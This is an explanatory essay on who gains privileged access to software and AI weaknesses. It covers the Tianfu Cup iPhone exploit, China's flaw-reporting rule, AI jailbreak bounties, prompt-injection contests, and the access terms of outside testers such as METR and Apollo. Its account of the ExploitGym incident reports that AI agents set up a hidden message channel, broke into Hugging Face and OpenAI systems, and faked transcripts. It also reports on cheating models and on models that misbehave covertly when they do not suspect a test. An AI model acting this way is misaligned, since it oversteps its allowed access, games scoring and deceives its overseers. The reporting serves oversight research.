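Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own, a leading international hacking contest, in 2014 and nearly 80% in 2017, according to Lawfare. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained that flaws lost their "strategic value" once researchers revealed them abroad. Threatpost reports that Zhou wanted the researchers and their knowledge to "stay in China". The Chinese government barred researchers from foreign contests at about the same time, and in November 2018 a domestic alternative, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu.

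On 17 November Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 won $200,000 there for an attack that took over an up-to-date iPhone when its owner visited a malicious web page. Brandon Azad of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, independently discovered the flaw it used and reported it to Apple on 6 December. Apple fixed it on 22 January 2019 (Beer, 2019, *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5*), so iPhones were exposed for 66 days after the contest.

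Attackers used the flaw during that time to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) confirms that fewer than a dozen websites with content related to Uyghurs carried the attacks over roughly two months. Apple gives no starting date and does not mention the Tianfu Cup. Its figure also covers other flaws, which Apple repaired in February. A 2021 MIT Technology Review article, excerpted in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*, places the two months between Zhao's win and Apple's January repair.

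The same article reports that US surveillance had detected the attack and collected its full details, which matched those of Zhao's attack. US officials concluded that the winning attack had gone quickly from the contest to Chinese intelligence.

The American account is more likely than coincidence, although the evidence for the match is not public and comes from a rival government. Google's researchers noticed that the attackers' code was built much like Zhao's, and people who find the same flaw independently often exploit it differently. Coincidence is still possible. Beer calls the case a "collision", in which several parties find the same flaw, and thought this one was very simple to find. Zhao denied involvement and told MIT Technology Review that he could not remember who had received the code. He suggested that the attackers had used it after Apple fixed the flaw, but Threatpost notes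 that both Apple and Google documented earlier use.

Nobody has publicly established who passed the attack on. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (Benincasa, 2024) places several of the contest's sponsors, including Huawei and the security firm Qi An Xin, in the top tier of companies that supply flaws to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Lawfare reports that staff at i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024, believed that security agencies passed attacks from the Tianfu Cup to contractors. This is evidence that such routes existed, but it doesn't prove that Zhao's attack took one.

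The contest has since become more secretive. It returned under the Ministry of Public Security in January 2026, after a two-year break, and nobody published the results. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* (2026) puts the prizes at one million yuan (about $140,000), down from $1.9 million in 2021, and lists AI platforms among the new targets. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a competing programme, told Insurance Journal (2025) that outsiders see what such contests produce only when someone uses it on a real victim.

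### China's 48-hour rule

A contest collects only the flaws that people choose to submit. According to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), three Chinese government bodies issued a regulation in July 2021 that made reporting compulsory from 1 September.

Companies doing business in China must report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that this includes flaws that outside researchers report to a company, and flaws in products the company merely uses. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. If a company takes 120 days to repair a flaw after discovering it, the Chinese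 state could know about it for 118 days while users remain exposed.

The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with China's national emergency-response centre. The centre runs a database meant to help defenders, but a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military also have access to it. The Ministry of State Security has a separate database as well, to which 151 companies must contribute. Cary and Del Rosso count at least 1,955 flaws a year going into it, at least 141 of them critical. They infer from the Ministry of State Security's role that it almost certainly evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

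The government suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used across the internet. The legal basis for the suspension is unclear, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022).

The bug bounty specialist Katie Moussouris warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021) that the rule could turn Western bounty platforms into "a backdoor straight to the Chinese government". To keep receiving reports from Chinese researchers, a platform might have to pass them to the government within two days, even those about American products.

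The evidence on the rule's effects is mixed. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and called the rule a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to foreign companies. Benincasa found that their monthly reports to Microsoft rose from an average of 18 before the rule to 22 after it, and those to Apple from six to 11. Software makers therefore still hear about flaws, but the Chinese state may hear at almost the same time. It can use a flaw immediately, while the maker has to write, test and distribute a fix.

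### An advantage for sale, and one that an employee stole

The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, belongs to the security company Trend Micro. The initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies that make the affected software. HackerOne and Bugcrowd instead run bounty programmes on behalf of those companies, as TechTarget explains.

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally gives a software maker 120 days to fix a flaw. If the maker misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, the initiative publishes a limited warning with advice on how users can protect themselves. It promises never to keep a flaw secret because the maker does not want to deal with it.

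Trend Micro may also send its own customers filters that block attacks on the flaw, as early as the day it tells the maker. According to *About TrendAI™ Zero Day Initiative™ (ZDI)*, in 2024 these filters reached customers an average of over 90 days before the maker's repair. Trend Micro thus uses its lead time as organiser commercially. If two hospitals run the same vulnerable software and only one pays Trend Micro, that one gets about three months of extra protection.

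Trend Micro has a conflict of interest, because slow repairs make its filters more valuable. Its deadlines counter this by pushing makers to act. It also set shorter deadlines, of 30 to 90 days, for flaws that remain after a faulty repair. The arrangement is easier to defend than the Tianfu Cup because Trend Micro states openly who benefits, the maker learns of the flaw straight away, and everyone eventually gets the repair.

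An organiser's own employees can also abuse its records. A HackerOne employee who sorted incoming reports had access to them from 4 April to 23 June 2022. The employee copied other people's reports and sent them to the affected customers under the alias "rzlr", asking for a second reward. The employee contacted seven customers, according to The Stack (2022). A handful of the submissions earned money, according to Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022).

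Researchers often find the same flaw independently, so a duplicate report does not normally look suspicious. On 22 June one customer doubted that a duplicate was genuine and told HackerOne. The company identified the employee and cut off their access in less than 24 hours (The Hacker News, 2022), and dismissed them by the end of the month. Its own checks had not caught the employee in eleven weeks. The thefts cost customers money but did not create new attackers, because the employee sent the stolen reports to companies already entitled to see them. With the same access, the employee could have sold the reports to criminals.

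### What AI developers offer

A developer that runs a bounty on its own model receives every report about the model's weaknesses. OpenAI has a public programme for ordinary abuse and safety issues and a restricted one for the most dangerous problems.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, covering problems such as an agent leaking a user's data after reading hidden instructions. It pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem if the researcher can reproduce it consistently and suggest a fix, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs private campaigns for particular dangers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

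One of these, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened to applicants on 23 April and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five forbidden biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered the same top prize for ten questions. OpenAI invites people it has vetted and reviews applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. It later moved the programme to GPT-5.6, and earlier entrants did not have to reapply. OpenAI therefore has a lasting list of people skilled at breaking its models, like the lists its prize contests produced.

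Entrants must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Read literally, the agreement would stop an entrant from warning Google that the same prompt also works on Gemini. The full prize goes only to the first person to succeed. Someone who finds a different universal jailbreak a day later is not guaranteed a reward, even though OpenAI learns that method too.

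In May 2025 Anthropic offered similar rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, and ran the programme through HackerOne. A developer that uses an outside platform has to trust the platform's staff as well as its own with reports on its most serious weaknesses.

Anthropic's earlier tests of the classifiers suggest that who can enter affects what a contest finds. In the first, 183 people recruited through a restricted bounty spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online for a week, and 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got past all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had revised the classifiers to refuse fewer harmless questions, which may have made them easier to beat. But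 a small vetted group can miss attacks, and a developer that relies on one may become too confident in its safeguards.

### Gray Swan's contests

A developer's bug bounty normally covers only that developer's models. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, runs public contests in which people attack models from many developers. It has worked on these contests with AISI and several of the developers.

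*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held that spring in which entrants tried to make AI agents break rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in which entrants tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. An attack succeeded only if the agent obeyed without giving its user any sign of it.

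| | Rule-breaking contest | Hidden-instruction contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Share that succeeded | About 3% | About 3% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

Every model in the later contest was vulnerable to some attacks. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

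Even the lower rate is not very reassuring, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. At 8.5%, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some are far more skilled than others. Someone who has the record of successful attacks can skip most of the trial and error and start with those that worked before.

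Defenders can also use the record. A developer can train its next model to resist the attacks, and a company choosing an agent for its customer service can see which models fail least often. Whoever has all the data can see which entrants break many models. A competitor could use the record to decide which of its defences to fix first, or to persuade customers that a rival's product is unsafe.

The organisers of the hidden-instruction contest gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave AISI and CAISI the full set. They released to the public the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family but on none of the closed models.

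This keeps developers from studying working attacks on their competitors' models, but it gives the two governments a fuller record than any developer has. CAISI works with intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has its own interest in breaking into systems. The attacks passed from a contest to a government, as the Tianfu Cup's winning attack probably did. But in this case the organisers stated publicly who would get the data, and the affected developers received their share so that they could strengthen their models. There is no evidence that either government has used the attacks against anyone.

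Like Trend Micro, Gray Swan can use what entrants find to improve the products it sells. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, so he had both a stake in Gray Swan and a duty to one of the developers whose models its contests test. No public report suggests that Kolter passed contest data to OpenAI. The written division of the data is useful partly because it would make any such transfer a clear breach.

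### Why model weaknesses outlast software flaws

Secrecy about a software flaw matters most before the repair. Once Apple had changed the faulty code, Zhao's attack no longer worked on any iPhone that installed the update. Cary and Del Rosso compare stored flaws to raspberries because they spoil quickly, which is why an intelligence agency needs a constant supply. After a repair, publishing the details does little harm and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake. (It still endangers people who have not updated.)

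A language model has no single faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse a known attack or add a filter that detects it, but a reworded version may still get through. In the rule-breaking contest, Zou and colleagues found that attacks often carried over between models and between tasks, and that larger and more capable models were not much more resistant. In the hidden-instruction contest, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, whereas an iPhone attack would not normally work on an Android phone because the two run different code.

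CAISI's tests of Chinese models indicate that specific attacks go out of date, much as software flaws do, but the underlying weakness remains. The common jailbreak that defeated DeepSeek's model in 2025 mostly failed on American models, so public knowledge of the method had evidently helped only some developers. GLM-5.2 later resisted the publicly known hijacking attacks, but CAISI's automated system found new ones that worked.

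Open-weight models make the problem worse. If someone publishes an attack on one, its developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, which will stay vulnerable.

In practice, software and models differ less than these examples suggest. Many owners of old phones and industrial machines never install updates, and programmers have repeated the same types of mistake for decades. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also change a filter for every user at once, which Apple could not do with the iPhone. But unlike Apple, which knew exactly what it had fixed, a developer that blocks a jailbreak can't be sure how many close variants still work.

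### Secrecy and publication

The strongest argument for secrecy is that these weaknesses last a long time. A universal jailbreak for biology questions could help someone make a weapon, and it might work on several companies' models. If OpenAI published one as soon as it had updated its own filters, people could try it on a competitor's model the same day. OpenAI also pays its entrants, who know the terms before they start.

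On the other hand, secrecy leaves other developers exposed to attacks they could have prepared for, and as the iPhone case shows, a secret attack is most valuable to whoever intends to use it. Secrecy also means the public hears about failures only if the company responsible chooses to mention them. A developer could say that dozens of vetted experts had attacked its model without saying how many succeeded or how long it took them.

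Organisers could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing results but not attacks, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI could say how many people entered its biology bounty, how many found a universal jailbreak, and whether its fixes withstood a second attempt. Its agreement with entrants covers "findings" as well as prompts, which is broader than the danger requires.

The Zero Day Initiative's deadline would not work for the attacks themselves. The threat of publication works in software because the maker can usually repair a flaw within four months. An AI developer might try in good faith for four months and still have a vulnerable model, and publication would then give everyone a working attack.

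A deadline for telling other developers would be safer. OpenAI could test a winning prompt on its competitors' public models, take a few weeks to strengthen its own defences, and then privately send the prompt to any company whose model failed. It would give up a small commercial advantage, and the attack would be more likely to leak because more people would know it. That risk is probably worth taking for a prompt that draws out help with biological weapons, since an attacker who finds the same prompt independently will use whichever model still answers.

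## Outside testers working under contract

People who enter OpenAI's biology bounty sign a strict agreement but see little more of the model than a customer would. Professional testing organisations sign similar agreements and see much more, including unreleased models, raw reasoning and, in August 2026, the records of a serious accident. METR and Apollo Research, the two best-documented cases, work with many of the same developers but finance themselves in opposite ways.

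### METR's terms

METR depends on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals. One of its donors, AISI, tests models from the same companies as METR. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept money from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

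METR accepts free use of the developers' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This access is worth a lot of money, and Barnes gave it as one reason why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR's right to publish has grown since its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. It did those tests under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. METR now publishes its own reports, although developers often review them first. When OpenAI required approval of the GPT-5 report in August 2025, METR noted that no other report on its website had been subject to that condition. Approval then became OpenAI's normal practice, applying also to METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

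OpenAI approved the GPT-5 text with changes. METR's Lucas Sato said METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent OpenAI. He said none of these cuts affected the conclusions or the tone.

Anthropic had even broader rights when METR reviewed part of its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether. It did neither, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made it harder to veto publication quietly. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

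### Apollo Research's terms

Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models, and says it has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release. It asks them to pay the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo tests. It also bars employees with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation.

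| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors and a small EU contract; developers supply free use of models | The developers it tests |
| Example of access | GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and raw reasoning | GPT-5.5 with its reasoning |
| Example of time allowed | About four weeks for GPT-5 | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What it publishes | Its own reports, minus redactions | Research of its own, minus sensitive details; developers also publish its results in their safety documents |
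| Who reviews the text first | OpenAI's legal and communications staff; Anthropic, with a veto, for the 2026 review | Its published norms set no rule |

Fees and donations can both create conflicts of interest. A company that pays Apollo can hire another tester next time, whereas METR would lose no fee by angering a developer. But donors also have aims. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many testing organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for more testing. Opponents can then say that the campaigners are trying to create work for allied testers. Leicht would prefer ordinary commercial testing firms, with governments and other outsiders deciding when to employ them. Apollo's fees are a step towards this, but its clients are the companies it tests.

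### Six days inside OpenAI

METR got the deepest access that it has described after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. During the tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices to find out how the agents had behaved and why.

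According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They all installed software from the same internal store, and one agent discovered it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

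The agents' reasoning showed that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and many of the agents had such tasks. Within hours they worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in. But they believed that the scoring software would read the full transcript of their actions and reject a flag they had not earned. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

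Someone who knew only that the agents had broken into Hugging Face would probably have guessed that they were stealing answers. That mistake could lead a developer to hide its answer keys better and leave the impossible tasks in place.

METR also found that agents had learned to fake parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 of about 1,300 cases, the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but the discovery matters because transcripts are evaluators' main evidence of what a model did.

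The investigators got better evidence by asking for more. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, starting on 29 July, and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample would miss agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had used the board. The new material helped the team correct errors. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

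METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which no human could have read in full in six days. Using Sol was awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents were running on it, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Sol also made many ordinary mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

OpenAI also placed limits on the investigation:

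- It set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. How training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate were all out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had locked the model away after the incident.
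- OpenAI could redact anything non-public. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in public. METR paraphrased some of the others.

OpenAI gave feedback on METR's report before publication, but METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident, which drew on METR's work. METR won the right to state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It flagged one removed passage, about how the research model was trained and used.

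On the forum LessWrong, where METR's report was titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. METR had said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

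METR's report was still damaging to OpenAI, which had volunteered most of the evidence. The restrictions seem to have affected which questions METR could ask much more than how it answered them. This is a serious limitation, because OpenAI had the most to lose from the excluded questions, such as whether its fixes would work.

The investigators also had an information advantage. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them recalls starting work a week before OpenAI gave new details at Black Hat, a security conference. METR published on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit. Until then, its team knew more about how frontier agents cooperate, cheat and hide their tracks than almost anyone outside OpenAI. The team will keep part of that lead because it has read the 70 or more passages of reasoning that the public cannot see in their original form.

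### How much access is enough?

Developers decide most of these terms case by case. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels to make it easier to describe what a tester was given. They treat access to the model, information about it and time separately, because a tester can have plenty of one and little of another.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
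|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code doesn't define these standards precisely, but Charnock and colleagues suggest that their three levels of access correspond to the standards.

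METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit neatly into any level. METR had only black-box access to the model, as in AL1, but OpenAI's account of internal incidents gave it more than minimal information. Reporting the three matters separately would describe this test better than a single level, and would stop a developer from advertising "AL2" based on extensive documents and three days with the model.

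Apollo argues that black-box tests are becoming unreliable as models get better at recognising them. Reading a model's chain of thought shows whether it mentions being tested, but not whether that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A tester can find that out only by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers deleted passages suggesting that o3 was being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A tester who saw only o3's normal behaviour would have underestimated how often it misbehaves when its reasoning doesn't suggest a test. Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation because an ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning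 in this way.

Even the chain of thought can be incomplete. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned the suspicion in only 0.8%. A tester who could only read its reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo therefore wants outside testers to have at least the model's raw reasoning, versions with reduced safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and access to its internal activity. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders should have an equivalent tool. Apollo wrote the proposal with AVERI, an organisation that promotes auditing of AI companies.

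Apollo's minimum would count as AL3, which Charnock and colleagues would reserve for unusual cases. Apollo has a commercial interest in deep access because it sells tests that need it. But its argument rests on experiments by two developers as well as its own expertise, and the experiment with o3 is hard to dismiss. The disagreement is mainly about the expense and risk of deep access, without which there would be little reason to limit it.

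### What a tester could take away

Deeper access makes a test more reliable, but it also gives the tester more information worth stealing, selling or taking to a new job. Charnock and colleagues describe both effects, and most of the risks in the table come from their paper. The risk from raw reasoning is inferred from OpenAI's limit on quotations.

| Access | What it adds to a test | What the tester could misuse |
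|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Basic checks for dangerous abilities | Early knowledge of what the model can do |
| A version with reduced safeguards | A measure of raw ability | Help with a real cyberattack |
| Raw reasoning | Evidence of intentions and of suspected tests | Material for studying or imitating how the model reasons |
| Probabilities of possible next words | More precise measurements | Clues to the model's size and design |
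| Internal activity and further training | Evidence of suspicions that the model does not mention | Chances to tamper with the model, copy its design or steal its weights |

The risks further down the table also last longer. Knowing a test score early is worth little once the model goes on sale, but knowing how the model is designed could help a competitor until it catches up.

An employee can pass on such knowledge without copying any files. Suppose a tester learns that a developer spent six months on a training method and then gave it up. If the tester later joins a rival that is about to try the same method, merely showing doubt in a meeting could save the rival six months. A non-disclosure agreement forbids this, but nobody could prove it had happened. Barnes mentions "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as a problem for METR's recruitment, and the same pay gives testers a reason to leave.

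METR limits the damage one person could do by letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the unreleased model's outputs, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). There is no documented case of anyone at METR or Apollo selling a developer's secrets or taking them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, and note that banks and drug companies already show outsiders sensitive material under controlled conditions. They add that even when testers are honest, someone at the developer has to set up and supervise their access, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

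Refusing access also has drawbacks. Without the agents' raw reasoning, METR could have counted the messages about Hugging Face but would have struggled to explain them. A developer that kept its reasoning records from every outsider would protect its methods, but the public would have to trust the developer's own account of any accident.

### Does dependence soften the findings?

A developer that dislikes a tester's report can choose not to invite the tester again. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes its members choosing outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A tester that isn't invited back loses its early look at the model, and perhaps its reason to exist. A tester might therefore soften a sentence or leave out a doubtful finding without anyone asking it to.

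METR's record shows how much it relies on invitations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve, including every report on an American model, were partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

The best evidence that dependence has some effect comes from METR's own footnote to the Hugging Face report. METR wrote that it depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and was conscious that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns affected "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission suggests that METR was not trying to hide its bias, but readers still cannot tell which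 sentences would have been different without these concerns.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that METR devoted much of a short summary to reassuring readers. METR argued that OpenAI's discovery of the model's cheating was a good sign because it suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. Apollo's test complicated this argument because GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without saying so, as Mythos Preview mostly did.

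But METR also warned in the same summary that it would worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and that a normal test before release could not settle the question. A tester mainly trying to please OpenAI could have left this warning out.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is better evidence of independence. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

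Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. Nobody outside could have found the mistake. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic agreed to correct the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original so that the correction would not hide the error.

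METR did all this while Anthropic held a veto, but METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the model had by then been on sale for months without any sign of such automation. Criticising a company's reasoning harms the company less than telling it that its product is unsafe. Apollo has gone that far at least once. In 2025 it advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often the model deceived people, and Anthropic published the advice in its safety document. By then Anthropic had a later version to release, so it could publish the advice without cancelling the launch.

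Leicht describes an opposite pressure on testers, to produce frightening results. Such results make a model sound powerful, so developers may be happy to publicise them and give access to testers who produce them. A tester that wants to please a developer might then exaggerate what a model can do while playing down how badly the developer manages the model. This would be harder to notice than simple flattery, because dramatic findings look like proof that the tester is independent.

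Testers have some leverage over developers too. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so a developer that dropped METR would have trouble finding a replacement with the same reputation. That reputation would be much less useful to developers if METR's approval were automatic.

METR and Apollo have published too much criticism to be writing only what developers want. Their dependence on developers probably matters most before testing starts, when a developer decides which model to share, for how many days, and which questions the tests will cover. A frank report on a narrow question can give the public a better impression of a company than a full investigation would.

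### Firms that sell both tests and training data

METR and Apollo depend on developers mainly for access, while Scale AI has depended on them for most of its business. Scale hires people to write and mark examples that developers use to train models. It also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to private questions, as marked by Scale's own experts.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 article on private evaluators, names OpenAI and Cohere as Scale customers whose models Scale also ranked. Like Truong and colleagues, it warns that such a company might choose questions to suit its clients, but it doesn't show that Scale did so. It also argues that the rankings could be biased even if everyone at such a company is honest, because the same experts may write the training examples and mark the tests, and a model trained on their answers will tend to write the way they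 like.

The researchers tested this with two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. The researchers chose these models because they had almost the same rank on Chatbot Arena. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained model A on Alpha's answers and model B on Beta's. Both trained models then responded to 805 new questions, and each company's expert picked the better response.

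| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The two judges disagreed about which model was better. On a rating scale like Arena's, model A was 7 points ahead with Alpha's judge, which is almost an even split, and 81 points behind with Beta's. For comparison, developers boast about leads of 5 to 20 points.

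To measure each judge's bias towards its own company's model, the researchers took the votes that model received from its own judge, subtracted the votes it received from the other judge, and divided by the sum of the two:

Alpha: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 12.9%

Beta: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 10.5%

Both apparent biases come from the same difference of 93 votes. The experiment shows that the judges disagreed in the expected direction, not that both were biased. If model B really was better on 61% of the questions, Claude judged fairly and only GPT-4o favoured its own side. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped settle this. Human experts may also be less attached to their own style than language models. The effect is plausible, but its size at a real company could be quite different.

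Scale's clients had another reason to worry, because orders for training data reveal a developer's plans. If a developer asks for 20,000 worked examples of tax returns in Japanese, the supplier can guess what kind of product is coming, and for which country, long before anyone tests the finished model. A data supplier can therefore know more about those plans than an evaluator such as METR, which usually sees a model only when it is nearly complete.

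In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. News outlets soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, intended to stop working with it for fear of exposing its plans to a competitor. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, but had reportedly begun before the sale.

There is no public evidence that Scale gave Meta any client's data, and Scale said it would protect its customers' information. The clients' fear was still reasonable, because although a contract can keep files from a new part-owner, Wang had run Scale while it worked for Meta's rivals and knew what they had been buying. Meta also became part-owner of a company that ranks Meta's models, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody at Scale ever changes a score.

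### When a developer buys the tester

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software lets companies attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. Many of those applications run on models from OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI probably gained less private information from this purchase than Meta could have gained from Scale. Promptfoo's basic tool runs on the user's own computers, so the company need not see the results. The tool is also open source, and OpenAI said it would stay that way. Anyone can inspect the code for tests that unfairly favour OpenAI's models. But OpenAI now employs the people who decide which attacks to add next. They could spend more time on weaknesses common in other companies' models, and a user would see only a useful new test. No evidence has emerged that they have done so.

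The purchase could also change what customers are willing to share. A bank that had let Promptfoo's engineers see how its chatbot failed might not want to do so again once those engineers worked for a company trying to sell it a different chatbot.

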